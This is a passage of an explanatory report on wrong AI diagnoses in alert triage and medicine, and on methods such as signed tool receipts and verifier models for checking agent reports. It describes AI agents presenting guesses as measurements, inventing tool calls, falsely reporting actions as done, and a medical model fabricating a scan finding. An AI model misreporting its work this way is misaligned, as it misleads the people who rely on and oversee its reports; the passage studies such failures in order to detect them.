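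A wrongly dismissed alert is harder to notice because nobody is expected to look at it again. High accuracy figures can also hide the error. Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real break-ins. It passes 40 to a human analyst, including 7 of the break-ins, and dismisses the other 960, including the remaining 3. Its accuracy is 96.4%, even though it missed 30% of the break-ins.

- Of its 960 dismissals, 957 are correct, or 99.7%.
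- It has missed 3 of the 10 break-ins, or 30%.
- It has sorted 964 of the 1,000 alerts correctly, or 96.4%. An agent that dismissed everything would score 99%.

A security team therefore needs to know what share of real attacks the agent misses. To find out, someone has to re-examine alerts it dismissed, which is slow when mistakes are rare. In this example, a random sample of 100 dismissed alerts would include none of the three break-ins 72% of the time. The team could also stage harmless attacks and count how many the agent dismisses, but real attackers may do things the team didn't think to stage.

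False alarms are much easier to count than missed flaws, since somebody reads every one. The curl team can say that 40 of the scanner's 45 reports weren't security flaws, but it can't say how many flaws the scanner overlooked. The team can also wrongly dismiss a report, though it now assesses minor reports in public, so outsiders can object.

### Time saved and time lost

AI can also save time. *Time Travel* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to search a program's past versions for the change that introduced a bug. Seven developers who didn't know the code each solved one problem with the tool and another by hand. They reported that the tool cut their debugging time by 45.6% on average for certain kinds of bug. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) reports that programmers saved a third of their time with a tool that lets them compare how a program behaves when it runs.

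People's impressions of an AI tool can differ from its measured results. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports a small experiment in which seven programmers found error messages easier to read and less demanding after a language model had rewritten them. But they didn't fix significantly more bugs, or fix them significantly faster.

Whether an agent saves time overall depends on how often it is right and how long people pursue its wrong diagnoses. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to find a fault alone and half an hour with a correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, she spends *w* minutes on it before starting again alone. An agent that is right with probability *p* then saves her 30*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) minutes on average. If the agent is right 60% of the time, it saves her time on average as long as she spends less than 45 minutes on each wrong diagnosis. If it is right 90% of the time,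 that limit rises to four and a half hours.

By this measure, even a fairly unreliable agent can be worth using if people abandon its bad ideas quickly, which the programmers in hallucination loops didn't do. The calculation also counts only the engineer's time. At Meta, applying the advice may have taken minutes, but it exposed data for about two hours. A company could save time on nearly every problem and still lose overall if one wrong fix does enough damage.

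### What incident reports cannot show

The reports about Meta and Amazon don't show how often this happens. To work out a rate, someone would need to know how many times employees followed an AI's advice, including the times it was right or did no harm. Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

The public learned about these two incidents because journalists obtained internal documents. The AI Incident Database's public record of the Meta case, *Incident 1471*, is based on a single press article. An incident that never reached the press would probably be missing from such a database, as would smaller losses, such as an afternoon that a student spends on wrong fixes. The press may also exaggerate AI's share of the problem, because an outage linked to AI attracts more attention than an ordinary one.

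Counts also depend on how people classify each case. A researcher who relied on Amazon's description of the cause as "unrelated to AI" would not count the wiki incident. A researcher who relied on the OECD summary might count Meta's agent among those that changed a system by themselves, although Meta says the agent only posted an answer.

A company could measure the rate by logging each diagnosis an agent gave, whether anyone acted on it, and what the cause turned out to be. The curl team has done part of this by publishing a verdict on each of the 45 reports in one batch. Following one of them would have created a security flaw. Because the batch is so small, the scanner's long-run rate of such reports could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 12%.

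<!-- Note to the editor: measured error rates from deployed ticket-routing and alert-triage systems are missing, because the research for this section contained none. The 1,000-alert example is invented arithmetic. -->

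## What happens when clinicians and patients receive wrong AI diagnoses

Medical researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice by giving doctors cases with known answers and deciding in advance which cases will come with wrong advice.

A complete experiment has three conditions: no advice, correct advice and deliberately wrong advice. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right with no advice, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Correct advice then raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 20. A study without the no-advice condition can measure only the 35-point difference between correct and wrong advice, which overstates the harm wrong advice does compared with using no AI. Some of the best-known studies lack the no-advice condition.

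### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

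| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists scored almost the same. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right.

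The researchers simulated the AI by choosing its suggestions themselves, while the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed product. These figures don't predict what happens in a screening clinic, because AI systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient depended on the answers in the study. The effect in a clinic may not be smaller, though, because the frequent errors gave the study's radiologists more chances to become suspicious.

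An AI can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because the same readers did better unaided, the AI made their performance worse rather than merely failing to help. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it points to the same danger as a wrongly dismissed security alert.

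People also follow wrong advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Telling doctors that advice comes from an AI may therefore not help much, just as the bot's label did not prevent the incident at Meta.

### Wrong advice from a language model

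A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis with reasons for it, rather than a category or a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases.

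Nobody had to use the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups did.

Doctors who received unaltered advice named the right disease as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice included planted errors. The gap was similar on a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, 84.9% to 73.3%. Both comparisons understate the effect of the errors, because three of the second group's six cases had none. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group would have been right about 62% of the time on the cases with errors, instead of about 90%.

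That is a large loss, but it also means that the doctors usually found the right disease despite the bad advice, unlike the radiologists in Dratsch's study. This may be partly because these doctors could choose whether to look at the advice. The trial had no unaided group, so it doesn't show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The course didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. It may have protected them somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

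*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 223 health professionals worked on simulated cases with and without AI advice. Correct advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Rare blood diseases

Researchers can also study the mistakes a model makes on its own. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 doctors at a large Chinese hospital, from those just out of residency to consultant haematologists (specialists in blood diseases). Each doctor diagnosed each of five real cases three times, first from the admission record, then after seeing a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

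The list helped the doctors who weren't blood specialists so much that their scores no longer differed significantly from the haematologists'. The haematologists started with high scores and didn't improve significantly. Reading the model's reasoning didn't significantly improve either group's scores any further.

When the right disease was missing from the list, the gains mostly vanished. Yu and colleagues estimate that the odds of no improvement were about 46 times higher in those cases, though with so few doctors the plausible range runs from 6 to more than 5,000. They describe the incomplete lists as misleading, but their measure of no improvement includes both answers that stayed the same and answers that got worse. A junior doctor who had no idea of the diagnosis before or after reading ten wrong suggestions would count as not improving. The result is therefore good evidence that doctors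 relied on the list for the answer, but weaker evidence that bad lists led them to abandon correct answers.

The doctors rated the model's help much lower when its list lacked the right diagnosis. But they gave their ratings after Yu and colleagues had revealed the answer, so the low ratings don't show that the doctors had noticed the omission in time.

### A copilot in the consultation

When a doctor and an AI reach the same wrong diagnosis, the case itself may have misled them both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that separates such coincidences from the AI's influence. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, which followed scripts of deliberately difficult cases. An AI copilot listened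 to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but displayed them in only 140, chosen at random. In the other 120, the researchers could count how often doctors agreed with suggestions they had never seen.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot wrong: doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis first | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Copilot right: doctor gave the same right diagnosis first | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
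| All consultations: doctor's first diagnosis was right | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

The first column suggests that about 20 of the 29 shared errors would have happened anyway. Without the hidden condition, a reader would probably have blamed the copilot for all 29. Cusacovich and colleagues call the remaining difference of about 17 percentage points a possible sign of overreliance. It could be due to chance (P = .09), since only 98 consultations had a wrong suggestion.

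The second row of the table shows that correct suggestions raised the doctors' agreement with the copilot by about 18 points, nearly the same amount as wrong ones. This suggests that the doctors could not easily tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

The totals also give a rough estimate of how many correct diagnoses the wrong suggestions displaced. Subtracting the second row from the third leaves 14 correct first diagnoses in the 47 cases where the wrong suggestion was hidden (30%) and 6 in the 51 cases where it was visible (12%). These numbers are small, and the estimate assumes that whenever the copilot was right, every correct diagnosis matched the copilot's.

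Overall, the copilot still helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the copilot took about 35 seconds longer. However, the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which favored the copilot. The company that makes the copilot is also among the study's listed affiliations.

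### Expertise and the kind of task

Less expert doctors seem to gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice. The non-specialists in Yu's study gained most, and the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's lost most. In Madrid, the copilot raised accuracy by about 35 points among the doctors who did worst without it and made no clear difference among the best. It helped most on the hardest quarter of cases, raising accuracy by 44 points, but lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the easiest.

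The Madrid differences are probably exaggerated. Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as hard if the unaided doctors had often missed it. Some of those misses were bad luck, so the next doctors to see these cases would have done better on average even with a useless copilot. The ranking of doctors has the same problem. The loss on easy cases is still plausible, because a doctor who already has the right answer can only keep it or change to a wrong one.

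The task matters as well. Sánchez suggests that AI has done best in mammography and colonoscopy because the software points to a spot that the doctor can look at, whereas checking a diagnosis backed by an argument takes about as much work as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the radiologists' poor results with suggested BI-RADS categories, which gave them a conclusion but no particular spot to inspect. Radiologists have even less to check when the AI misses a cancer.

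Doctors may also lose expertise when they use AI every day. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of their colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, that rate was 22.4% for the colonoscopies they did without AI. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall, and the study doesn't show whether it lasted. If the loss is real, routine use of AI weakens the independent judgement doctors need when the AI is wrong.

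### From a wrong diagnosis to a harmful treatment

Most of these experiments end when the doctor names a disease, before any treatment, so they measure how often doctors accept a wrong diagnosis but not how often patients are harmed by it. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may order a test that reveals the mistake before treatment begins, or the treatment for the wrong disease may be the same as for the actual one.

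*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, describes an older study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Automated readings had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm and prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. If both percentages refer to all the misread recordings, about four in ten accepted errors led to unnecessary treatment. The article also mentions a study in which false alerts from prescribing software led doctors to make more prescribing errors overall.

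Trials of language models have begun to cover treatment, though without deliberately inserting errors into the models' advice. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one in which 92 doctors chose tests and treatments for five complex cases based on real patients. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references did significantly better than those with only the references.

The most detailed evidence comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists then looked for mistakes in the diagnoses and in the plans for tests and treatment, without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

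The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the AI-assisted management plans more often than the unassisted ones, but had no overall preference on diagnosis. Their comments mentioned missing or incorrect diagnoses about equally often in both groups. AMIE seems to have helped the cardiologists more with managing disease than with diagnosing it.

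In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported that AMIE had made a clinically significant statement that was probably invented. In one case, AMIE described an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle's inner surface that was not in the scan report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked. In another, two scans gave different figures for how much blood the heart pumped out with each beat, and AMIE wrongly identified one as an error. Both figures were accurate, but the patient had been treated between the scans and AMIE had no access to the dates.

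A cardiologist with the patient's chart could correct that inference, whereas the engineer in the checkout example had only the agent's report. The 6.5% includes only the fabrications that the cardiologists noticed. Any they missed may have been counted among the errors the specialists found, or not counted at all. Google staff helped run the trial, and the cardiologists worked from old records, so no patient received the treatment they proposed.

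NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez. A claim doesn't establish that the AI was wrong or that anyone relied on it.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

A doctor can check an AI's advice against an examination, test results and years of training. A patient at home usually has none of these, and she also has to supply the information the AI relies on. If she leaves something out or misreads the answer, she may take the wrong action even if the model reasons well.

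Suppose a man of 58 asks a chatbot what to take for heartburn. He doesn't mention that the pain began as he climbed the stairs or that his left arm aches, because he blames dinner. The chatbot recommends an antacid, which is reasonable advice for what he typed. Now suppose he mentions everything, and the chatbot replies that indigestion is possible, but that his symptoms can be signs of a heart attack and he should call an ambulance. He remembers "indigestion is possible" and goes to bed. He stays at home in both cases, even though a benchmark that gave the chatbot his full symptoms would count its answer as correct.

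A model's score on medical records is weak evidence of how well it would serve patients directly. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model was correct or close in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The researchers gave the model each patient's medical profile and history, whereas someone at home would have to know which parts of their history mattered.

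Yu and colleagues advise against self-diagnosis with chatbots because, they argue, untrained people often fail to report their history objectively and want a single definite answer rather than a list of alternatives. This is their opinion as doctors, since they tested no patients. They also cite a counterexample, in which a family used ChatGPT to identify a rare neurological disease that doctors had long misdiagnosed. But the family had given the chatbot clinical data from those doctors.

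A chatbot that asks good questions might make up for a poor description. The man with heartburn would have been safer with one that asked when the pain began and whether he felt it anywhere else. Medical Economics describes a comparison, based on patient examinations in several specialties, in which evaluators rated an AI favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaints and 85% of the time for taking a medical history. They rated its human counterparts favourably 50% of the time on both.

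A system that decides who needs care can reassure someone who is seriously ill or send someone to a clinic for nothing, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage without a specialist reading the image. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with retinal damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. At those rates, it would wrongly reassure about 13 of every 100 people with the damage and send about 9 of every 100 without it to a needless appointment.

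The rates alone aren't enough to tell whether patients are better off. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital, and 20 of them have an emergency. A cautious chatbot sends all 20, along with 300 people who don't need to go. A less cautious one sends 16 of the 20 and only 50 of the others. If eight of the 20 would have stayed at home without any advice, the less cautious chatbot still halves that number, even though it misses four emergencies, provided that people follow its advice. A fair study therefore needs a group who decide without a chatbot. It also needs to record what people do afterwards, because some people, like the man who went to bed, don't follow correct advice.

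### When following the AI reduces errors

For doctors, too, following an AI's advice should be compared with deciding without it. If the AI is right more often than the doctor, following it can prevent more errors than it causes, even if the doctor would never have made some of the new errors.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI's announcement accompanying an October 22 paper in *Science*, reports the largest published gap in diagnostic accuracy between AI and physicians. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, works through a case step by step. Several AI instances propose diagnoses, debate them and choose further tests by weighing what each would add against its cost. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases,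 the figures were 80% and 47%.

Suppose a doctor adopts the AI's diagnosis in every case. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the doctor alone is right with probability *d*, and their errors are independent, then in 100 cases the doctor avoids an average of 100 × *a*(1 − *d*) errors and makes 100 × (1 − *a*)*d* new ones. The table applies these formulas to Microsoft's two results and to a hypothetical specialist who is more accurate than the AI.

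| | Doctor right alone | AI right | Old errors corrected | New errors made | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard journal cases | 36% | 83% | 53 | 6 | +47 |
| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 42 | 9 | +33 |
| Invented specialist | 90% | 80% | 8 | 18 | −10 |

In practice, the errors are probably related, because a confusing case is hard for everyone. That would lower the number of corrected errors and the number of new ones by the same amount. The last column would stay the same because it is the difference between the two accuracy rates.

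The six new errors on the journal cases would affect real patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without the AI. These errors might also do more harm than the doctor's own, for instance if they led to surgery more often. But each new error would have to do almost nine times as much harm as an old one before the doctor would do better to ignore the AI, or about four and a half times as much for the emergency cases.

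Doctors would do best to accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, but that requires telling the two apart. The invented specialist has 18 correct diagnoses to lose and only 8 to gain, so she benefits from the AI only if she switches to its right answers more than 2.25 times as readily as to its wrong ones. The Madrid doctors moved towards right and wrong suggestions about equally, but they still gained overall because the copilot was right in 62% of the consultations.

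Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Automation-bias experiments with planted errors can't detect this loss, because they measure what happens when doctors trust an AI too much.

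Some of the gap between AI and doctors comes from which doctors were tested. 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report on Microsoft's announcement, relays TechCrunch's objection that the physicians in the test were internists and general practitioners, while in a hospital, specialists or a team would handle cases this difficult. The physicians' accuracy also depended on whether they could use reference materials. Without them, they were right only 22% of the time. A hospital deciding whether its own specialists should defer to the AI would need to know how accurate those specialists are.

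Journals publish cases because they are unusual, while a family doctor mostly sees common illnesses that she already diagnoses well, so an AI has fewer errors to correct. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test was a simulation and didn't establish what happened to patients. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

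Breast screening with AI has already been tested on real patients. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the AI failed to mark, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds, but the rate was no higher with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The radiologists in MASAI were presumably as open to automation bias as those in the experiments, but the AI was right often enough to outweigh it.

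The calculation can also go badly wrong if a hospital assumes that its AI is accurate. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors and nurses receiving the alerts saw one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out the error rate, and nobody had told them about the cases in which the model gave no alert.

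<!-- Note to the editor: studies of patients who use chatbots to decide whether to seek care are missing, because the research for this section contained none. The heartburn case and the 1,000-user triage figures are invented, and the retinal-screening figures come from a different kind of system. A randomized trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in which members of the public used chatbots on medical scenarios, is worth looking up; I know of it only from memory and have not used it. -->

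## Keeping observations and inferences apart in an agent's report

The engineer with the slow checkout page approved six servers because the report worded a guess the same way as two measurements. Doctors, accident investigators and intelligence analysts also write for readers who can't repeat the work, and their professions require them to separate what they found from what they think it means.

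### Rules in three professions

Many clinicians write their notes under four headings: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan (SOAP). StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, describes what belongs under each. "Stomach pain" goes under Subjective because it is the patient's own description, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a finding and goes under Objective. The diagnosis goes under Assessment, where the clinician lists the possible diseases from most to least likely, including less likely ones that could harm the patient, and gives the reasoning. The Plan covers the tests that would settle any doubt, ideally with the next step for a positive and a negative result.

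American accident investigators put facts and causes in separate documents. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, a federal regulation, distinguishes the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) factual accident report from its Board accident report, which gives the probable cause. The factual report draws no conclusions about the cause, according to the trade publication BJTonline. Courts can admit the factual report as evidence in a lawsuit, but the law bars every part of the Board's report from suits for damages.

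Outside companies and agencies help the NTSB find the facts, but its guidance (NTSB, 2024) reserves the analysis and the probable cause for the Board alone. A company whose engine is under suspicion can therefore supply data about it but can't write the conclusion. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for an investigation, which is far too slow for an outage.

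Intelligence analysts have less time, so they keep facts and judgments in one document and mark which is which. Their rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. They must also:

- state any assumption the argument depends on, and what follows if it is wrong
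- assess plausible alternative explanations
- acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusion
- identify signs that would change it
- use fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" always means 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%

ODNI wants analysts to state the main message first and forbids them to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so they can't satisfy the directive by hedging everything.

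Even trained analysts have had trouble with confidence labels. The National Intelligence University found that agencies used the labels inconsistently because the directive requiring them did not define them.

### The checkout report, rewritten

An agent's report needs most of the same parts, plus instructions for undoing whatever it recommends, since the diagnosis may be wrong. Each observation should come with its query, time and source so someone else can repeat it.

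The agent also has to keep the user's guesses out of the observations. In an example from *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), "the pump hums but does not start" is an observation, while "I think the non-return valve is faulty" is a proposed cause. The paper's system keeps the proposed cause as a hypothesis, which can influence the diagnosis only if a cited observation supports it and it passes a separate check.

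Suppose the agent in the checkout example had sent this report:

> Checkout is slow because the servers lack capacity. Heavy traffic has pushed their processor usage to 97%. Adding six servers will bring the page back to normal.

The table rewrites it using only what the agent knew at the time.

| Part | Rewritten text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | Checkout is slow. The cause is undetermined, and a two-minute check should narrow it down. | The original opened with a guess. |
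| Observed | (1) The page took 8 seconds at 19:40, from the page-timing metric. (2) The 12 servers' processors averaged 97% from 19:35 to 19:40, from the processor metric. | The engineer can repeat both queries. "Heavy traffic" has gone because the agent never counted customers. |
| Not checked | Customer numbers, the cache, this afternoon's software release. | The original gave no hint that these were still open. |
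| Inferred cause | Possibly a shortage of servers. | "Because" presented this as a finding. |
| Rival causes | A failed cache; a fault in the new release. | Both could also overload the processors. |
| Evidence against the inferred cause | None found, but the agent has not looked for any. | The engineer can tell a search that found nothing from no search. |
| Confidence | Low. All three causes fit both observations. | A reason is more useful here than a percentage nobody has tested. |
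| Recommended action | Compare customer numbers and the cache's share of answers with the figures from noon. More customers and a normal share point to capacity. Flat numbers and a low share point to the cache. | The original went straight to a repair. |
| Stopgap, and how to undo it | If customers can't wait, add six servers. Shut them down to undo this. A faster page will not prove that capacity was the cause. | The engineer can still act, without recording the stopgap as the solution. |

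The new version is several times longer and names no definite cause. It also makes the agent's omission obvious. An agent that can list "customer numbers, the cache" in the third row can usually check them, and should do so before it sends anything.

Keeping this kind of record during the investigation may also improve the diagnosis. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks each possible cause into claims it can check. Specialist agents mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and the system ranks causes by supporting verdicts minus contradicting ones. In the shop, a capacity shortage would mean busy processors (supported) and extra customers (contradicted), so it scores 0. A failed cache would mean busy processors and a low cache share (both supported), so it scores 2. A cause that nobody has examined also scores 0, so the system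 separately tracks how many claims it has checked.

Bi, Jiang and colleagues compared this system with a version that kept no such record, on 66 real incidents. With the record, a judge's score for the final answers rose from 51.0 to 57.7. The average investigation took 457 seconds instead of 316 and used 218,000 tokens instead of 154,000, both increases of more than 40%. Some of the gain may come from the extra work. The system also completed fewer cases, 62 instead of 65, which its designers consider a reasonable trade-off for not closing cases early.

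### Checking claims against stored results

An agent can fill in the "Observed" row with things it never observed. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a defence that needs no second model. The program that runs the agent's tools stores a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs each receipt with a key that the model has no access to, so the model can't forge one.

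The model then labels each factual claim in its answer, and the program checks it according to the label. A claim about a tool's output has to match the numbers and facts on the receipt. A claim that nothing turned up has to be backed by a search that returned zero results. For an inference, the program checks only that the premises exist, not whether the conclusion follows from them.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained planted errors. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing turned up, and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per answer, at no extra charge. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the average across the six types of error, each with 200 cases, is 87%.

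The 82.3% figure matters most for diagnosis, and it depends partly on the model's own labels. If a model labels a guess as tool output, the program has to use a rougher comparison between the claim and the receipt. Claude supplied labels about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The program treated unlabelled answers as having no evidence.

Receipts would probably have shown that the security flaw in the credential vault was untested, because there was no test result to cite. They might not have exposed the mistake in Claude's claim of "no error movement at all" after a release, because there was a real search to cite, though a narrow one, and it had returned nothing. To catch that mistake, a checker has to compare the scope of the claim with the scope of the query.

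Stricter links between claims and sources help, but a genuine source can still fail to support the claim that cites it. *TRACER* (2026) requires each sentence to identify a particular tool call and to cite only text from that call's real output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes citing a source from being supported by it, and adds a third relationship for relevant evidence that the agent left out. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) links every sentence and chart in an article to its code or source, but claims only that the links make the article traceable, not that they make it correct.

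Some systems combine the checks into a single score. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, has a model sort a report's claims into four groups and calculates

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where G is the total weight of the claims that the evidence supports, U of the unsupported ones, X of the contradicted ones, and K of those that offer a compatible alternative view. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily contradictions count. Measurements carry more weight than inferences. With Kamelhar's example settings, a report that scores at least 0.80 goes out unchanged. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites it, which takes one extra call. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again, typically at ten to a hundred times the cost of a rewrite.

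An average like this can hide a lack of support for the most important claim, the diagnosis. Suppose each measurement in the checkout report has a weight of 1 and each inference has a weight of 0.5 (invented values). Two supported measurements and two unsupported inferences score 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, so a model rewrites the report. If the agent adds two accurate but irrelevant measurements, the score rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 and the report goes out, although the diagnosis has no more support than before. A checker should therefore have to approve the claim about the cause separately.

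Kamelhar designed the method for incident reports but tested it on FEVER, a collection of fact-checking problems based on Wikipedia. In a run of 50 problems, weighting some types of evidence more than others made no detectable difference.

### Using a second model as a checker

Judging whether evidence supports an interpretation usually takes another model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes one such checker, Sauron, built to grade the work of AI agents. One model investigates and proposes claims, each with the location of its evidence. A separate verifier fetches that evidence from the original record and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve it. The verifier compares exact values mechanically, so a claim that an account lookup returned $200 fails if the record shows $250. Another model judges interpretations, seeing only the claim and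 the cited passage so that the investigator's argument can't influence it.

Sanayei and colleagues planted failures in 637 agent runs and paired each with a clean version. The table compares Sauron with two other checkers that received the agent's full record.

| Checker | Failures caught | False alarms | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 | 30 s |
| Autorubric | 84% | 13% | $0.26 | 14 s |
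| Gandalf | 74% | 7% | $0.99 | 66 s |

The other two also had access to the record, but they flagged clean runs more often than runs in which an agent's action had silently failed to change anything. Sauron compared the action with the final state and caught every such failure without a false alarm. An operations agent could make the same error by reporting a restart as done when nothing had restarted.

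Sauron did less well on real mistakes. It located 73% of the errors that people marked in 117 records of agents doing general research tasks, and 43% of those in 31 records of programming tasks. The run cost $841, roughly $5.70 per record. With a cheaper model, it cost $202 and Sauron located more of the errors, 77% in the research records and 57% in the programming records.

Checking every claim was also expensive for what it added. When Sanayei and colleagues switched off claim checking, the cost fell by 40%, while F1, a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, fell from 0.96 to 0.93. Removing the record of the agent's actions lowered F1 by five times as much. A company on a small budget should therefore give its checker the full record first, and could check only the claims about the cause and the recommended action.

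The checker also needs suitable questions. Riddell and colleagues gave their judge a checklist for deciding whether the evidence is sufficient for a causal claim. Its six headings are timing, frequency, mechanism, discriminability, provenance and granularity. The original checkout report fails on discriminability, because busy processors are consistent with all three possible causes.

A fixed rule can sometimes check whether the observations support a diagnosis. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a fictional medical case in which a model gave a diagnosis with 0.7 confidence and no laboratory results, and a human annotator marked it correct. The rule computed a risk score from eight facts. Because some were missing, it returned a range of 3 to 8, which was too wide to support a definite diagnosis. In another case, one blood count was missing, but the range was 7 to 9 and even a score of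 7 meant high risk, so the rule gave a definite answer. The rule contained no medical knowledge beyond the score, and the experiment covered only 20 cases, but an operations team could write similar rules, such as one that allows no capacity diagnosis without a customer count.

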